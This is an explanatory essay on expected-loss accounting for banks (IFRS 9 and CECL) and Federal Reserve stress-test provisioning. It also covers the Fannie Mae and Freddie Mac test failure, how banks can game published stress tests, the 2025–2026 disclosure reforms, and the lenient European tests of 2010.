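Before the current standards, banks did not provision for all the losses they expected. From the 1970s, US banks used the incurred-loss method, under which a bank recognised a loss only when it had probably happened. Walker (2019), in *Benefits and Challenges of the “CECL” Approach*, explains that this threshold delayed the recognition of losses. A bank might be confident that a recession would cause defaults next year, but it could not yet provision for them.

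After 2008, critics said banks had provisioned "too little, too late". Banks' allowances were too small at the peak of the boom, when adding to them would have been easiest, and banks then had to build them up during the recession. There is some evidence that the delay hurt lending. *The new era of expected credit loss provisioning*, a review from the Bank for International Settlements, describes research by Beatty and Liao on 1,370 US banks between 1993 and 2009, which found that recessions reduced lending more at banks that were slower to recognise losses. Those banks may also have been worse managed in other ways, so slow recognition may not explain the whole difference.

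The G20 governments asked for a more forward-looking method, and the accounting bodies produced two. IFRS 9, the international standard, took effect in 2018. Most large and mid-sized US banks adopted the American standard, Current Expected Credit Losses (CECL), on 1 January 2020.

### Twelve months or a lifetime

Both standards use the same basic formula for expected loss:

expected loss = sum over each year t of PD(t) × LGD(t) × EAD(t) / (1 + r)^t

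PD (default probability), LGD (share lost) and EAD (amount owed) mean the same as in the stress test's loan-loss formula, but they cover year t instead of a quarter. Dividing by (1 + r)^t discounts later losses at interest rate r, because a loss several years away costs less in today's money.

The standards differ in how many years of expected losses a bank must count. Under CECL, a bank counts every year of the loan's life from the day it makes the loan. Under IFRS 9, it counts only the next 12 months for a healthy loan (stage 1). If the risk of default has risen significantly since the bank made the loan, the loan moves to stage 2 and the bank counts the rest of its life. Loans already in default are in stage 3 and also need a lifetime allowance.

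Suppose a bank lends a company $100m for five years, to be repaid in one sum at the end. The company has a 1% chance of defaulting each year, the bank would lose 40% of the loan if it did, and the discount rate is 4%. Soon after the bank makes the loan, the company runs into trouble and the chance of default rises to 5% a year.

| State of the loan | Incurred loss | IFRS 9 | CECL |
|---|---|---|---|
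| New, 1% a year | 0 | $0.4m | $1.8m |
| Riskier, 5% a year | 0 | $8.9m | $8.9m |
| In default | $40m | $40m | $40m |

The incurred-loss column uses the strictest version of the method. In practice, US supervisors let banks hold an allowance against groups of loans, and their 2006 guidance suggested about one year of write-offs as a benchmark.

IFRS 9 gives a smaller allowance at first but a bigger jump later. Much of the jump depends on a judgment about what counts as a significant increase in credit risk. If the company's chance of default had risen to 3% a year, the allowance would be $1.2m in stage 1 and $5.3m in stage 2.

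CECL avoids this cliff but makes new lending expensive. The bank in the example loses $1.8m of capital on the day it makes a sound loan, but the interest that compensates it for the risk arrives over five years.

Default probabilities depend on the economy, so IFRS 9 requires banks to weight a range of possible outcomes by probability, as in the 70%, 25% and 5% calculation. A bank that used only its most likely forecast would set aside $1bn instead of $1.85bn. CECL also requires banks to estimate expected losses but does not require them to use several scenarios.

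### How the stress test projects the allowance

In a stress test, the bank's allowance has to grow as the hypothetical recession unfolds, and each provision reduces capital before the borrower defaults. How early this happens depends on how far ahead the test assumes the bank can see.

The Federal Reserve does not use CECL for this, although every bank it tests has adopted the standard. In the Federal Reserve's *Aggregation Models* (2025), the allowance at the end of each quarter equals the losses projected for the next four quarters, a horizon based on the 2006 guidance for the old method. The formula is

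provision = loss this quarter + change in allowance + (A* − A) / 9

A is the allowance the bank reports at the start of the test, and A* is the allowance it would need if it knew the severe recession was coming. A* is usually much larger, and the Federal Reserve spreads the difference evenly over the nine quarters.

Suppose the example bank's $8bn of losses include $3.8bn over the first four quarters, of which $0.4bn falls in the first, and $1.2bn in the fifth. The stressed allowance starts at $3.8bn and rises to $4.6bn a quarter later, because the four-quarter window drops the first quarter's loss and adds the fifth's. The starting figure is $1.95bn above the bank's own allowance of $1.85bn, and a ninth of that gap is about $0.2bn. Adding the first quarter's $0.4bn loss, the $0.8bn rise in the stressed allowance and this $0.2bn gives a first-quarter provision of $1.4bn, more than three times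 the quarter's actual loss.

Over the whole test, the bank's provisions equal its losses plus the allowance it needs at the end, minus the allowance it had at the start. If it expects another $1.7bn of losses in the year after the test, its provisions total 8 + 1.7 − 1.85 = $7.85bn, close to the $8bn it loses during the test.

For some loans, such as student and small-business loans, the Federal Reserve's models project write-offs instead of expected losses. Write-offs come some time after the borrower stops paying, so the Federal Reserve multiplies them by 1.15 when it calculates the allowance. It chose the largest multiplier it found in data from the 2008 crisis and the period shortly after it.

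### What CECL would do to the test

Under CECL, a bank that could foresee the whole scenario would have to recognise all the future losses on its existing loans at once. In the example, if all losses come from existing loans and none come after that further year, all $7.85bn of provisions move into the first quarter. The bank's total losses are the same, but it records them when it has earned almost none of the $5bn of income it will have by the end. Its CET1 ratio falls from 12% to about 4.7%, compared with a low of about 9% under the Federal Reserve's method.

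Real banks would see a smaller effect, partly because some of the losses in a test come from loans made after it starts. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, applied CECL to the 2018 test of 35 banks in *CECL and Stress Tests* (2019). It estimated that allowances would have jumped by about $230bn in the first quarter and that the banks' combined CET1 ratio would have fallen by 4.6 percentage points instead of 3.7, with the same total loan losses. The extra fall was still 0.9 points when the institute assumed that banks would take a year to recognise how bad the recession was, because the ratio reached its low point no earlier than that.

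Since 2018, banks in the European Banking Authority's stress test have projected their allowances under IFRS 9, moving loans into stages 2 and 3 as the scenario worsens. According to the Bank Policy Institute, the 2018 European and British tests both assumed perfect foresight. The Bank of England offset the effect on capital by lowering the capital hurdle for each bank. The effect is smaller under IFRS 9 than under CECL because most loans start with a 12-month allowance.

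The Federal Reserve concedes that CECL would best reflect banks' actual accounts. It has kept the one-year horizon because lifetime allowances would require it to extend the scenario for as long as the loans last, which for mortgages could mean decades. Trade groups also oppose adding CECL to the test because they say it would add complexity for little supervisory benefit, according to FindKnowDo's *Trade Groups Urge Fed to Revise Stress Test Framework*. Because the test leaves CECL out, a bank's reported capital could fall faster in a real recession than the test projects.

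### Do banks pay twice for the same loss?

Banks complain that provisions and capital requirements make them cover the same losses twice. The Basel II formula subtracts one year of expected loss from the capital requirement, because provisions should already cover it, but CECL deducts expected losses over the loan's whole life from capital. For the $100m loan, the difference is $1.4m. Abad, Ikeda and Suarez (2025) explain in *From Incurred to Expected Loss* that Basel III lets a bank count such an excess as tier 2 capital, a weaker kind, up to a limit. None of it counts towards the bank's CET1 ratio.

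The extra $1.4m covers losses in years two to five, which the formula leaves out, so this is not strictly double counting. A fairer complaint is that the bank has to count its later losses now but not its later interest.

The stress test raises a different problem, because it can count part of a bank's allowance against it twice. Suppose a cautious bank adds $1bn to its allowance before the test. It starts with $1bn less capital, and in return the test projects $1bn less in provisions. But the Federal Reserve spreads that credit over nine quarters. If the bank's capital reaches its low point in the fourth quarter, the bank has received only four-ninths of the credit, or $0.44bn, by then, and the other $0.56bn counts against it twice.

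The same smoothing also helps banks, usually more than it hurts them. In the example, only $0.87bn of the $1.95bn gap between the stressed allowance and the bank's own has counted against capital by the fourth quarter. The Federal Reserve says longer smoothing periods generally raise the lowest capital ratio. Its current treatment of allowances is therefore lenient overall, and banks would have a stronger complaint if the test combined CECL with perfect foresight.

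### The relief of 2020

The pandemic arrived less than three months after most large US banks adopted CECL. Expected losses rose sharply, and regulators worried that banks would cut lending in response to the fall in their capital.

In March 2020, US regulators let banks that adopted CECL that year delay its effect on their regulatory capital for two years and then phase it in over three. A bank could add back to its capital the whole initial effect of switching to CECL, plus 25% of any later rise in its allowance. If its allowance rose by $0.5bn on adoption and by another $2bn in the pandemic, it could add back $1bn, ignoring tax. Congress also allowed banks to postpone CECL itself. In 2020 and 2021, the European Union let banks add back all their new provisions on loans that were not in default, and less in each of the next three years.

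The relief left the banks' published accounts unchanged, so investors could still see the full allowances, but the capital ratios used by regulators fell by less. The relief also made CECL's effect on lending harder to measure, because it prevented part of the fall in regulatory capital that was supposed to harm lending.

### Does expected-loss accounting make lending less stable?

Accounting is procyclical if it leads banks to lend more in booms and less in recessions. Expected-loss accounting could reduce these swings or increase them, depending largely on whether banks foresee a recession.

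Suppose the example bank puts the chance of a severe recession at 5%, then raises it to 50% when one begins. Its expected loss rises from $1.85bn to $5bn, so it must add $3.15bn to its provisions at once, just as its borrowers need credit. If forecasters had raised the chance to 20% a year earlier, the bank would have added $1.05bn while its profits were still good, leaving $2.1bn to add when the recession began. The incurred-loss method would have delayed both charges until the losses were probable.

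Two studies disagree about whether CECL would have been procyclical in the 2007–2009 crisis. In *Current Expected Credit Loss*, a Bank Policy Institute paper, Nelson and Covas (2018) estimated the allowances banks would have had if CECL had already been in force. They found that it would have been highly procyclical, because economic models and forecasters generally fail to predict turning points. In *CECL and the Credit Cycle*, Loudis and Ranish (2019), who worked at the Federal Reserve, estimated that CECL would have slightly dampened the cycle, slowing lending growth before the crisis and raising it afterwards. They tried several assumptions about how predictable losses were and how banks managed their capital.

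Both studies had to guess how bankers would have used a rule that did not yet exist. Other simulations of this kind also disagree. Abad and colleagues list five that found expected-loss accounting would reduce the swings, including Loudis and Ranish, and three that found it would increase them, including Nelson and Covas. The Basel Committee's *The procyclicality of loan loss provisions*, a 2021 review of more than 90 papers, found only five that directly compared the new standards with the old method, and concluded that it was too early for a firm answer.

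Abad and colleagues instead modelled a bank that can change its lending, dividends and capital as the economy changes. The bank resembles a euro-area lender to companies, and its healthier borrowers have a default rate of 0.51% in expansions and 1.80% in contractions. The paper revises and extends Abad and Suarez's earlier *Assessing the Cyclical Implications of IFRS 9*. Abad and Suarez (2018) also noted in *The Procyclicality of Expected Credit Loss Provisions* that the new standards recognise losses sooner but respond more strongly to changes in the economy.

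| | Incurred loss | IFRS 9 | CECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in lending between expansions and contractions | 6.9% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average lending, compared with incurred loss | – | −0.9% | −13.5% |

IFRS 9 makes little difference on either measure. Its extra effect comes largely from loans moving into stage 2 together at the start of a contraction, which can leave the bank short of capital. CECL has a larger effect, mainly because it makes new loans less profitable, especially in contractions. It also makes the bank safer, because the bank responds by operating with less debt.

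The model's treatment of forecasting favours the old method. Every year of an expansion has the same 15% chance of ending in a contraction, so the bank never gets a warning and cannot build its allowance in advance. The results therefore apply more to recessions that come as a surprise than to those that forecasters see coming.

Abad and colleagues also tested a remedy: an extra 1% capital buffer that the bank builds up in expansions and can use in contractions. It narrowed the gap in lending by about two percentage points under all three standards, which is most of what CECL adds to the gap. Placing the buffer on top of existing requirements reduced average lending by 5–9%. Taking it out of an existing buffer avoided that reduction but raised the bank's probability of failure in contractions by 0.5–0.8 percentage points.

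### Evidence from 2020 and later

The pandemic was researchers' first chance to observe CECL in a recession. In *New Accounting Framework Faces Its First Test*, Loudis, Pechenik and colleagues (2021) studied US banks' allowances and lending, and found limited evidence that CECL had reduced lending. Hintze (2022), in *Fed Study*, summarised the result as faster reserve growth with an unsettled effect on lending. The American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2022) credited the capital relief rather than the accounting. The two effects are hard to separate in the US data because the relief was available to the same banks that had adopted CECL.

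China offers a better comparison because its banks switched to expected-loss accounting at different times. *When Forward-Looking Accounting Meets an Unexpected Crisis* (Chen and Huang, 2026) uses data on individual loans to compare banks that lent to the same borrowers during the pandemic. Banks using expected-loss accounting cut lending more sharply and charged higher interest margins than banks still using the old method, and the effects on the borrowing companies lasted. Weaker demand for loans is an unlikely explanation, since the borrowers were the same. However, banks that switched early could have differed in other ways that mattered in the crisis.

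*Switching from Incurred to Expected Loan Loss Provisioning* (Ormazabal, López-Espinosa and Sakasai) also found that, among systemically important banks from 74 countries, the switch to expected-loss provisioning led to higher provisions and less credit as conditions worsened. *How Does Loan Loss Accounting Influence Bank Lending?* (Yang, 2025) found that CECL made US banks less willing to lend because recognising losses earlier raised the capital cost of a loan.

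The new standards have benefits too. Ormazabal and colleagues found that expected-loss provisions predicted a bank's future risk better than incurred-loss provisions did. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Current Expected Credit Losses (CECL) Standard and Banks' Information Production* that CECL led US banks to gather better information and that fewer of their loans defaulted. Banks may therefore have been right to refuse some of the lost lending.

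Expected-loss accounting probably deepens the fall in lending when a crisis arrives without warning. The evidence comes mostly from one such crisis, in which governments supported borrowers on an unusual scale. A recession that builds slowly, as in 2007 and 2008, would be a fairer test of whether banks use the extra foresight that the standards require.

In May 2026 Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for the repeal of CECL (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed's Bowman calls for CECL repeal*, 2026). Repeal would change the allowances and capital that banks bring into the stress test. It would not require changing how the test projects provisions, because the Federal Reserve's model still uses the one-year horizon from the method CECL replaced.

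## What happens when banks know the test in advance

The Federal Reserve's formula for projecting provisions is public, and the rest of its stress-test models have been public since October 2025. A bank can therefore estimate much of its result in advance and adjust its business to improve that result. The United States had used a fully published test once before, to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders or guarantee them for investors. The test showed both companies to be safe until shortly before the government had to rescue them.

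### The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test

Congress ordered the test in 1992 and created a small regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to design and run it. Each company needed enough capital to survive ten years of severe conditions, plus another 30% of that amount to cover management and operational failures. It also had to meet a separate, fixed minimum of 2.5% of the assets it owned plus 0.45% of the mortgages it only guaranteed.

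*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) explains that the law determined much of the scenario. OFHEO had to run the test once with rising interest rates and once with falling ones, and count the worse result. The ten-year Treasury yield had to stay between 50% and 175% of its recent average, so a yield that had averaged 5% could fall no lower than 2.5% and rise no higher than 8.75%. OFHEO also had to find the worst loan losses in any group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the US population. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. It then assumed that house prices nationwide would follow the path they had taken from 1984 to 1993 in the region that includes Texas.

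OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the rule, which came into force in the third quarter of 2002. That year, in a paper for Fannie Mae, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag put the probability of a shock as severe as the one in the test at less than one in 500,000, and perhaps less than one in three million. They concluded that if the companies had enough capital to pass, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". At odds of one in 500,000, a government guarantee on $1 trillion of the companies' debt would have an expected cost of at most $2m.

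Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters the rule was in force. Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2% of its assets from 2003 to 2007, while the fixed minimum was between 3% and 4.5%, so the test did not affect how much capital the company had to hold. At the end of March 2008, with house prices already falling, both companies still had far more capital than the test required. On 6 September the government declared them insolvent and took control. The rescue eventually cost the Treasury $187.5bn.

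### An unchanged model and a mild scenario

OFHEO estimated its default model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. To see how much this mattered, Frame and colleagues ran the published model on the 30-year fixed-rate mortgages that made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. They gave it the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so any error came from the model, not the scenario. For the end of 2007, the model predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years, but about 2% did. During the crisis as a whole, actual defaults were four to five times the predicted number.

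The main problem was that borrowers' behaviour had changed. In data from before 2000, a borrower who had financed more than 90% of a home's price was about four times as likely to default as one who had financed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the first borrower was 16 times as likely to default. Re-estimating the same equations every quarter on the latest seven years of data would have cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. Adding variables such as local unemployment and local house prices would have reduced the errors further. Credit scores, which OFHEO had left out, made surprisingly little difference.

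The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% from peak to trough in the test and by 18% in reality. Worse, the test had prices rise by 2% over the first ten quarters before falling. New mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, so many loans were past their riskiest years by the time prices fell in the scenario.

Frame and colleagues estimated what the test would have shown with better models and a harsher scenario:

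| Default model | Estimated loss in September 2008, test's house prices | When the loss first exceeds 0.45%, test's house prices | When the loss first exceeds 0.45%, actual fall in house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated each quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around early 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | 3.7% | Second quarter of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

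(The losses are shares of the mortgage balance, after counting guarantee fees. The fixed minimum for guarantees was 0.45%.)

The second row contains the fairest criticism of OFHEO, because OFHEO could have re-estimated the model without foreseeing the 18% national fall in house prices, which few people predicted. But re-estimation alone would have given only nine months' more warning, and by then Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have had to raise a lot of capital quickly, charge more for guarantees or back fewer mortgages. Any of these could have deepened the housing slump.

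Even the best version of the test would have given little warning before mid-2006, because it covered only the mortgages the companies already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. Congress's audit office had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to include future loans, arguing that any assumption about them would be speculative. The Federal Reserve's assumption that a bank's balance sheet stays the same size is also speculative, but it at least means the test includes new loans to replace those that borrowers repay.

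### Did publishing the model cause the failure?

The 1992 law required OFHEO to publish the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to reproduce it. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model could not be "a black box", because the companies needed to anticipate their capital requirements. OFHEO therefore put every equation and parameter into a formal regulation. To change one, it had to propose the change, take public comments and get clearance from other agencies.

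Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies OFHEO regulated, spent $172m on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget each year. After it investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a provision in its initial 2005 budget withheld the money until its director was replaced.

Frame and colleagues suggest that the disclosure rules may be one reason the model went unchanged. The Bank Policy Institute's *Stress Testing* (2024), a reply to a paper by Tarullo, objects that Frame and colleagues have no direct evidence for this. It blames OFHEO's management, and says that full disclosure makes it more likely that someone will notice an outdated model.

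The institute is right that a published model can be updated and that the episode does not prove gaming. Frame and colleagues show only that the companies could have taken risks the model missed, not that they chose their mortgages to exploit it. But the institute's claim about outside scrutiny fits the case badly, because the parameters were public for six years and scrutiny did not lead OFHEO to change them. The people with the strongest reason to study the model worked for the two companies, and they had no reason to ask for a stricter one.

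### How a bank can exploit a known test

A bank can buy a hedge that pays out in the test but offers little protection in a real recession. Suppose the example bank, whose capital falls by $3bn in the scenario, spends $10m on a one-year contract that pays $1bn if share prices fall by more than half. The contract is cheap because investors consider such a fall very unlikely. Share prices fall by 58% in the 2026 scenario, so the test would count the $1bn payout. The projected fall in capital shrinks to $2bn and, with $0.5bn of planned dividends, the stress capital buffer drops from 3.5% to 2.5%. The bank has cut its capital requirement by $1bn for $10m. If share prices fall by 45% in a real recession, the contract pays nothing. If the recession develops slowly, the contract expires, and a new one costs far more because the danger is now obvious.

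In the late 2010s, some banks bought "macro hedges", which protect against a deep recession. According to Barr, these reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars before supervisors intervened. The Bank Policy Institute thinks critics greatly exaggerate the problem of gaming, but it accepts that banks used macro hedges and calls the Federal Reserve's restrictions on them sensible. The Federal Reserve had not published its full models when banks bought these hedges, but banks only needed to know that the next scenario would be another deep recession.

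The models matter more for a second kind of gaming, in which a bank moves into assets whose risk the model understates. Suppose the model applies a 6% loss rate, the average for the band, to all credit card borrowers within a band of credit scores. The true rate is 8% at the bottom of the band and 4% at the top. A bank that knows this can lend $20bn to borrowers at the bottom, who pay higher interest. The model projects a loss of $1.2bn, but the true figure is $1.6bn. The model was accurate for banks' previous borrowers but becomes inaccurate as banks respond to it. If many banks find the same gap, they may all make the same kind of loan, which would leave the system more exposed to a single mistake.

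Banks may also hold less capital above the requirement. Suppose the example bank has a required ratio of 8% but keeps 10%, in case the next test raises the requirement. If it could predict its result, it might keep only 8.5%. Its capital would fall by $1.5bn with no change in the requirement. This isn't gaming in the same sense, and the two sides largely agree that it would happen. Barr regards the extra capital as protection in a crisis, while the Bank Policy Institute regards it as a cost of uncertainty that makes loans more expensive.

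A supervisor who wanted the bank to have 10% could require it, but limits on the bank's dividends would then start with the first dollar of losses. With a voluntary cushion of two percentage points, the bank can lose $2bn before those limits apply.

The Bank Policy Institute gives several reasons to expect little gaming. Banks plan three to five years ahead, so they are unlikely to rebuild a lending business around a flaw in the test that the Federal Reserve might fix next year. Examiners can see unusual trades and ask about them. The Federal Reserve also changes the date on which it records trading positions, without telling banks beforehand. Regulators also let banks know all the ordinary risk weights, rather than keeping them secret to prevent gaming.

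The comparison with risk weights also supports the opposite conclusion. Banks exploited the weights before 2007 by buying highly rated mortgage securities. A stress test meant to correct for this will help less if banks can exploit it in the same way. The institute's argument is stronger for ordinary loans, which take years to build up and sell, than for trading positions, which a bank can change in a day.

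### The lawsuit and the new rules

In December 2024 a group of trade associations sued the Federal Reserve Board over the stress test. The plaintiffs included the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce, according to the Financial Services Forum's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency*. They argued that the Board should publish its models and scenarios for comment before using them to set capital requirements. The Board had announced plans to do much of this in the same month. Barr describes the announcement as both a response to the lawsuit and an attempt to anticipate it.

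In April 2025 the Board formally proposed averaging two years of results, and in October it published its models, several changes to them and the draft 2026 scenarios. This was the first time it had asked for comments on draft scenarios, as Mondo Visione's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency* (2025) notes. Six trade associations welcomed the change but complained that the Board still had too much discretion.

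Public comments also led to two new provisions in the final rules, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*. The Federal Reserve (2026) voted 6–1 on 30 September to finalise the rules, with Barr against. The Board will now ask for public comments every year on its scenarios and any material changes to its models. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on a Chinese financial news site, that the Board also opened a 60-day consultation on its model of noninterest income, such as fees, to reflect differences in how banks earn money.

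### The case for disclosure

The banks argue on legal grounds that a rule restricting what a company may do with its own money should go through the same process as other rules. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and explain their decision. The Federal Reserve did this for the formula that turns a test result into a capital requirement, but not for the models that produce the result. The Bank Policy Institute compares this to a speed limit set by a secret algorithm, which would make drivers go too slowly and still leave some with tickets.

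A second argument is that secret models are more likely to contain mistakes. Banks also run the Federal Reserve's scenario through their own models, which generally project much smaller losses than the Federal Reserve's. This doesn't show which models are right, because banks benefit from low estimates. The institute also says the Federal Reserve's model projects lower trading revenue when markets are volatile, although clients tend to trade more at such times and banks have usually earned more. It cites a test in which the market shock had JPMorgan Chase lose $18bn on trading in a single day, about ten times its loss in the worst quarter of 2008. That comparison favours the institute's argument, because JPMorgan was one of the stronger banks in that crisis. Still, outsiders can only judge whether $18bn is reasonable if they can see how the Federal Reserve chose the shocks.

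The institute's best evidence is about the difficulty of planning for model changes. In 2023 two banks' capital requirements rose by more than four percentage points, apparently because the Federal Reserve had changed how it projected revenue at the US subsidiaries of foreign banks. For the example bank, a four-point increase would be $4bn, a third of its capital. Banks have about one quarter to meet a new requirement, so a bank without a large cushion might have to stop paying dividends or reduce its lending even if its own risks had not changed. Advance notice of a model change would give the bank time to raise the capital or to show that the change was a mistake.

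Bowman argues that openness also benefits the public. In a statement, she said the reforms preserve the test's strength by making it transparent, detailed and sensitive to risk, and give the public more assurance that it captures the risks banks take. A secret model can be too lenient for years without anyone outside the Federal Reserve knowing. Academics and critics of the banks can now check the models too, and might find places where the models understate losses.

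### The case against disclosure

Barr's first concern is that the models will become outdated. In his dissent from the October 2025 proposals, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he warned that a long public review of each change would make it hard to keep up with new products and risks. He cites Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as the precedent. The Federal Reserve should find updating easier than their regulator, OFHEO, did, because it is more independent and does not depend on Congress for its budget. The Bank Policy Institute adds that the Federal Reserve could make an urgent change first and take comments afterwards. But staff may still propose fewer changes if they know each one will bring months of argument.

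He also expects comments to push the models toward lower projected losses. Banks have good reason to point out only the errors that overstate their losses. Suppose a model has ten errors that each raise the projected loss by $0.1bn and ten that each lower it by $0.1bn, so that they cancel out. If comments lead the Federal Reserve to fix eight of the first group and two of the second, each correction removes a real error, but the total loss is now $0.6bn too low. The industry's requests include avoiding double counting and recognising the effects of hedges, which would usually reduce projected losses, and dividing loans into finer groups, which could raise or lower them.

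Barr thought the weakening had already begun. The October 2025 proposals changed the models for loan, trading and operational losses. In the 2024 or 2025 tests, these changes would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, equivalent to about $115bn of capital. The Board said a new revenue model would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the model relied partly on the industry's own estimates of noninterest income and expenses, which banks would have reason to make optimistic.

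Finally, disclosure is hard to reverse because the Federal Reserve cannot make published models secret again. If banks exploit the models, it can only replace them, and it would have to publish the replacements too. The proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but, according to Barr, did not try to estimate by how much.

The timing of disclosure matters as well as the amount. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve recorded trading positions on 17 October 2025, a week before the Board voted to propose the draft scenarios, so banks could not rearrange those positions after seeing the draft. But a published loan model stays in force from one test to the next, and banks can gradually adapt their lending to it. Publishing a scenario after recording the banks' positions is therefore less risky than publishing a model, as long as the next scenario is not too similar to it.

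The new rules combine published models with narrower ranges for the scenario, so banks can predict more of the test than before. Early signs of trouble would include banks holding less capital above their requirements, and rapid growth in types of lending where the Federal Reserve's models project much smaller losses than the banks' own models do.

### Separating the test from capital requirements

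Tarullo proposed a different solution in 2024. Ideally, he would keep the link between the test and capital requirements but use several scenarios and update the models regularly. He doubts that the Federal Reserve could sustain this against pressure from banks and its own preference for routine. He therefore leans, "quite reluctantly", towards ending the automatic link. Supervisors would still test the banks every year and publish the results, but ordinary capital rules would set the requirements, which would be raised to replace the lost buffer.

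Barr adopted the idea in September 2025 and added details. Most banks other than the eight most important to the global financial system would have a fixed buffer of 2.5%. Banks with large trading businesses would need a larger buffer, based on the risks of their trading positions. In exceptional cases the Board could order a bank to raise its capital, based partly on its test result.

This would remove the main legal reason for publishing the models, since they would no longer set a requirement. It would also remove much of the incentive for gaming the test. Supervisors could try unusual scenarios without suddenly changing a bank's required capital, or run a special test at the start of a crisis. Tarullo adds that capital requirements would be less likely to change when a different party won the White House.

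The main drawback is that requirements would fit individual banks less well. Suppose two banks each have $100bn of risk-weighted assets and plan $0.5bn of dividends. In the test recession, the first loses $3bn of capital and the second $6bn.

| | Bank that loses $3bn | Bank that loses $6bn |
|---|---|---|
| Required ratio, buffer based on the test | 8% | 11% |
| Ratio after the recession and dividends | 4.5% | 4.5% |
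| Required ratio, same 5% buffer for both | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Ratio after the recession and dividends | 6% | 3% |

The two banks together have $19bn of capital under either system, but with a common buffer the safer bank has more than it needs and the riskier one falls below the 4.5% minimum. The actual loss of precision would depend on how well the new trading rule worked. It would be small for the many banks that already have the minimum buffer of 2.5%, and largest for those with unusually high buffers.

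Supervisors could correct the second bank's shortfall by ordering it to raise more capital. The Bank Policy Institute argues that this would make the original problem worse by replacing a formula based on secret models with a private judgment that a bank could hardly challenge. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, likewise argues in *Stress Testing and Star Chambers* that Tarullo's options would make capital planning more uncertain. A formal right of appeal would answer part of this objection, but it would also slow supervisors down.

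Tarullo also concedes that senior people at the Federal Reserve and the banks would probably give less attention to a test that no longer set capital requirements. The banks invested in better data and models partly because a bad result could stop their dividends.

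## Why the European tests of 2010 and 2011 passed banks that soon failed

A stress test can mislead even if banks don't game it, when the supervisors who run it have reason to avoid bad news. Europe's tests of July 2010 and July 2011 are the best-known examples. They passed Allied Irish Banks, Dexia, Bankia and the two main Cypriot banks, all of which needed rescuing within two years.

### The July 2010 test

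By the spring of 2010, investors doubted that Greece could repay its debts, and therefore doubted that banks holding Greek bonds were safe. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), an advisory body of national supervisors, coordinated a test of 91 banks that held 65% of the EU's banking assets. To pass, a bank needed a projected tier 1 ratio of at least 6% at the end of 2011.

CEBS (2010) announced the results of the 2010 test on 23 July. The banks' projected losses totalled €566bn, but income absorbed most of them, and the combined tier 1 ratio fell only from 10.3% to 9.2%. Seven banks failed the test, with a total shortfall of €3.5bn. In the US test a year earlier, ten of the 19 banks had been short by a combined $185bn.

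The 2010 test assumed a mild recession. According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), EU output in the scenario was flat in 2010 and fell by 0.4% in 2011, after an actual fall of 4.2% in 2009. Yet CEBS put the probability of this recession at 5%, as London South East reported, and gave a lower probability to a version with an added government-debt shock. US regulators had put the probability of their own scenario at 10–15%, so a low stated probability does not guarantee a demanding test.

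The debt shock reduced the value of Greek government bonds by 23.1%, Irish bonds by 12.8% and German bonds by 4.7%. But CEBS applied these losses only to each bank's trading book, which contains securities the bank expects to sell. Banks kept far more of their government bonds in the banking book, alongside their ordinary loans. If a bank keeps a bond until the government repays it in full, a temporary fall in its price causes no loss. Excluding the banking book from these losses was therefore reasonable only if every government was certain to repay.

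The hurdle was also easier than the American one. It was set in tier 1 capital, which includes some hybrids, securities that combine features of shares and debt and absorb losses less reliably than common shares. The US test had a second hurdle for common equity, which accounted for nearly all of the shortfall the test found. CEBS's *Questions & Answers 2010 EU-wide stress testing exercise* (2010) says that Europe could not copy this hurdle because EU countries had no shared definition of core tier 1, the highest-quality capital. CEBS considered the definition of tier 1 precise and harmonised, but according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011), national supervisors defined tier 1 inconsistently too.

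National supervisors also controlled much of the rest of the test. They ran it for their own banks, reviewed the banks' estimates and set the assumptions for property prices in their countries. In the adverse scenario, several assumed that prices would fall by 10% a year, but one assumed rises of 2.0% and 2.7%, the same as in the benchmark forecast.

### How the Irish banks passed

Allied Irish Banks (AIB) finished the test with a tier 1 ratio of 6.5% and €352m more capital than the hurdle required, according to AIB's *CEBS Stress Test* (2010). Bank of Ireland (2010) reported a ratio of 7.1% and a surplus of €933m.

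AIB's result depended heavily on announced plans. It started with €8.5bn of tier 1 capital and would earn €0.9bn over the two years, but it would lose €9.8bn on its loans and other banking-book assets, even before the debt shock. Those losses would have wiped out its capital. The official result still left it with €5.3bn, because the test counted capital raising and asset sales that banks had announced by 1 July. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the pass assumed AIB would complete a €7.4bn plan to raise capital by the end of the year. AIB's risk-weighted assets also shrank by 39% during the test, so its capital ratio rose from 7.0% to 7.2% in the recession before the debt shock reduced it to 6.5%.

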